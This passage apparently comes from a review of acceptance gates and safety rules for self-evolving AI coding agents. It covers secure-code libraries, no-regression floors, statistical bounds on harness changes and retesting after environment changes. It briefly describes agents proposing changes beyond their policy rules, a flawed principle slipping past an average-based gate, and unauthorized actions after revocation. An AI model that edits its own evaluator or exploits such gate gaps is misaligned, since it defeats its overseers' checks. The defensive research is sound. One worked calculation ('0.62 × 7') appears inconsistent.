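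Guo and colleagues tested PRECEPT with three coding agents on short Python tasks from families the system had not learned from. Without the library, 80% to 82% of the agents' working code was secure, compared with 97% to 98.5% when they used it. The library did not reduce how often the agents wrote working code. In a single shorter run without the acceptance conditions, 90.0% of the working code was secure, compared with 96.4% in a single run that used them.

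The method didn't help on tasks from real software projects, where only about 13% of working code was secure with or without it. Another weakness is that the floor applies only to the average over all tasks. One learned principle was to fill in templates with a Python function that treats double braces specially, which broke templates that used double braces in one group of tasks. On those tasks, 72% of the runs in which the agent opened the principle failed the functional tests, compared with 33% of the other runs. The principle still passed the gate because the overall average stayed above the floor. A separate floor for each important group of tasks would give better protection, though each group would need enough test runs to measure its performance.

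### Statistical bounds on repeated gains

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, show how to limit the chance that an accepted change makes an agent worse overall. A harness is the code, prompts and tools around a language model. Their rule measures a candidate separately on tasks where the current agent fails and tasks where it succeeds. Let $Z$ be the current failure rate, $L$ the improvement in the overall score that comes from the failed tasks, and $\delta$ the largest average change allowed on the successful ones. The overall gain is then at least

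$$L - (1 - Z)\,\delta$$

Suppose the agent fails 40% of its tasks, and a candidate fixes enough of them to add 8 percentage points to the overall score. If the average score on the other 60% changes by at most 5 points, those tasks can lower the overall score by at most 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, so the net gain is at least 5 points.

The rule must also allow for measurement error. If each of the three quantities could be off by 2 points, the guaranteed gain shrinks to 8 − 2 − 0.62 × 7, or about 1.7 points. The gate accepts the candidate only if this figure is above zero.

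Cai and colleagues prove that these guaranteed gains add up over many rounds, with a stated probability of error for the whole run. To keep that probability at 5% over 100 rounds, each round can have only a 0.05% chance of error on average, which takes far more test runs than a single comparison at 5%. The gate also needs fresh measurements after each accepted change, because the new version fails on different tasks.

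The rule stops working as the agent gets better. An agent that already succeeds on 95% of its tasks can gain at most 5 points. With $\delta$ at 5 points, the rule has to allow for a loss of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 points, which leaves at most 0.25 points, and even a small measurement error uses that up. Cai and colleagues propose another rule for this stage, based on evidence about how much each candidate actually loses.

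The guarantee from Cai and colleagues doesn't conflict with the drift example by Moser and colleagues. Cai and colleagues assume that the test tasks represent what users do and that the score measures what matters. The second assumption fails in the drift example, where the score leaves out slow correct answers. An average also gives little protection against rare violations, such as the unauthorized actions that follow an occasional revocation.

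### Which rules have evidence behind them

| Rule | How researchers tested or supported it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep constraints and the evaluator outside the editable code | Soni tried to make the agent propose changes beyond its policy rules | Gaps in the evaluator itself |
| Set a no-regression floor | Guo and colleagues tested three agents on new tasks | Losses in one small group of tasks |
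| Preserve standing release invariants | Soni checked every state of small models at each release | Differences between the model and the running code |
| Use statistical acceptance bounds | Cai and colleagues proved theorems under stated assumptions | Rare violations that barely change the average |
| Retest when the environment changes | Zhang and colleagues compared old and new scores in 72 histories and in another 48 | Changes nobody reports and combinations nobody tests |
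| Pause when nothing passes | Zhang and colleagues used 24 histories, and pausing mattered in one | Harm caused by stopping |

Retesting the running program is a good rule to adopt first if the evaluator is already out of the agent's reach. It needs no new theory, and in the 72 histories it removed every unsafe program that the main tests could detect. Retesting the program and its fallback every night, instead of waiting for news of a change, would also catch the effects of unannounced changes, provided the tests use the live permission rules and not an old copy.
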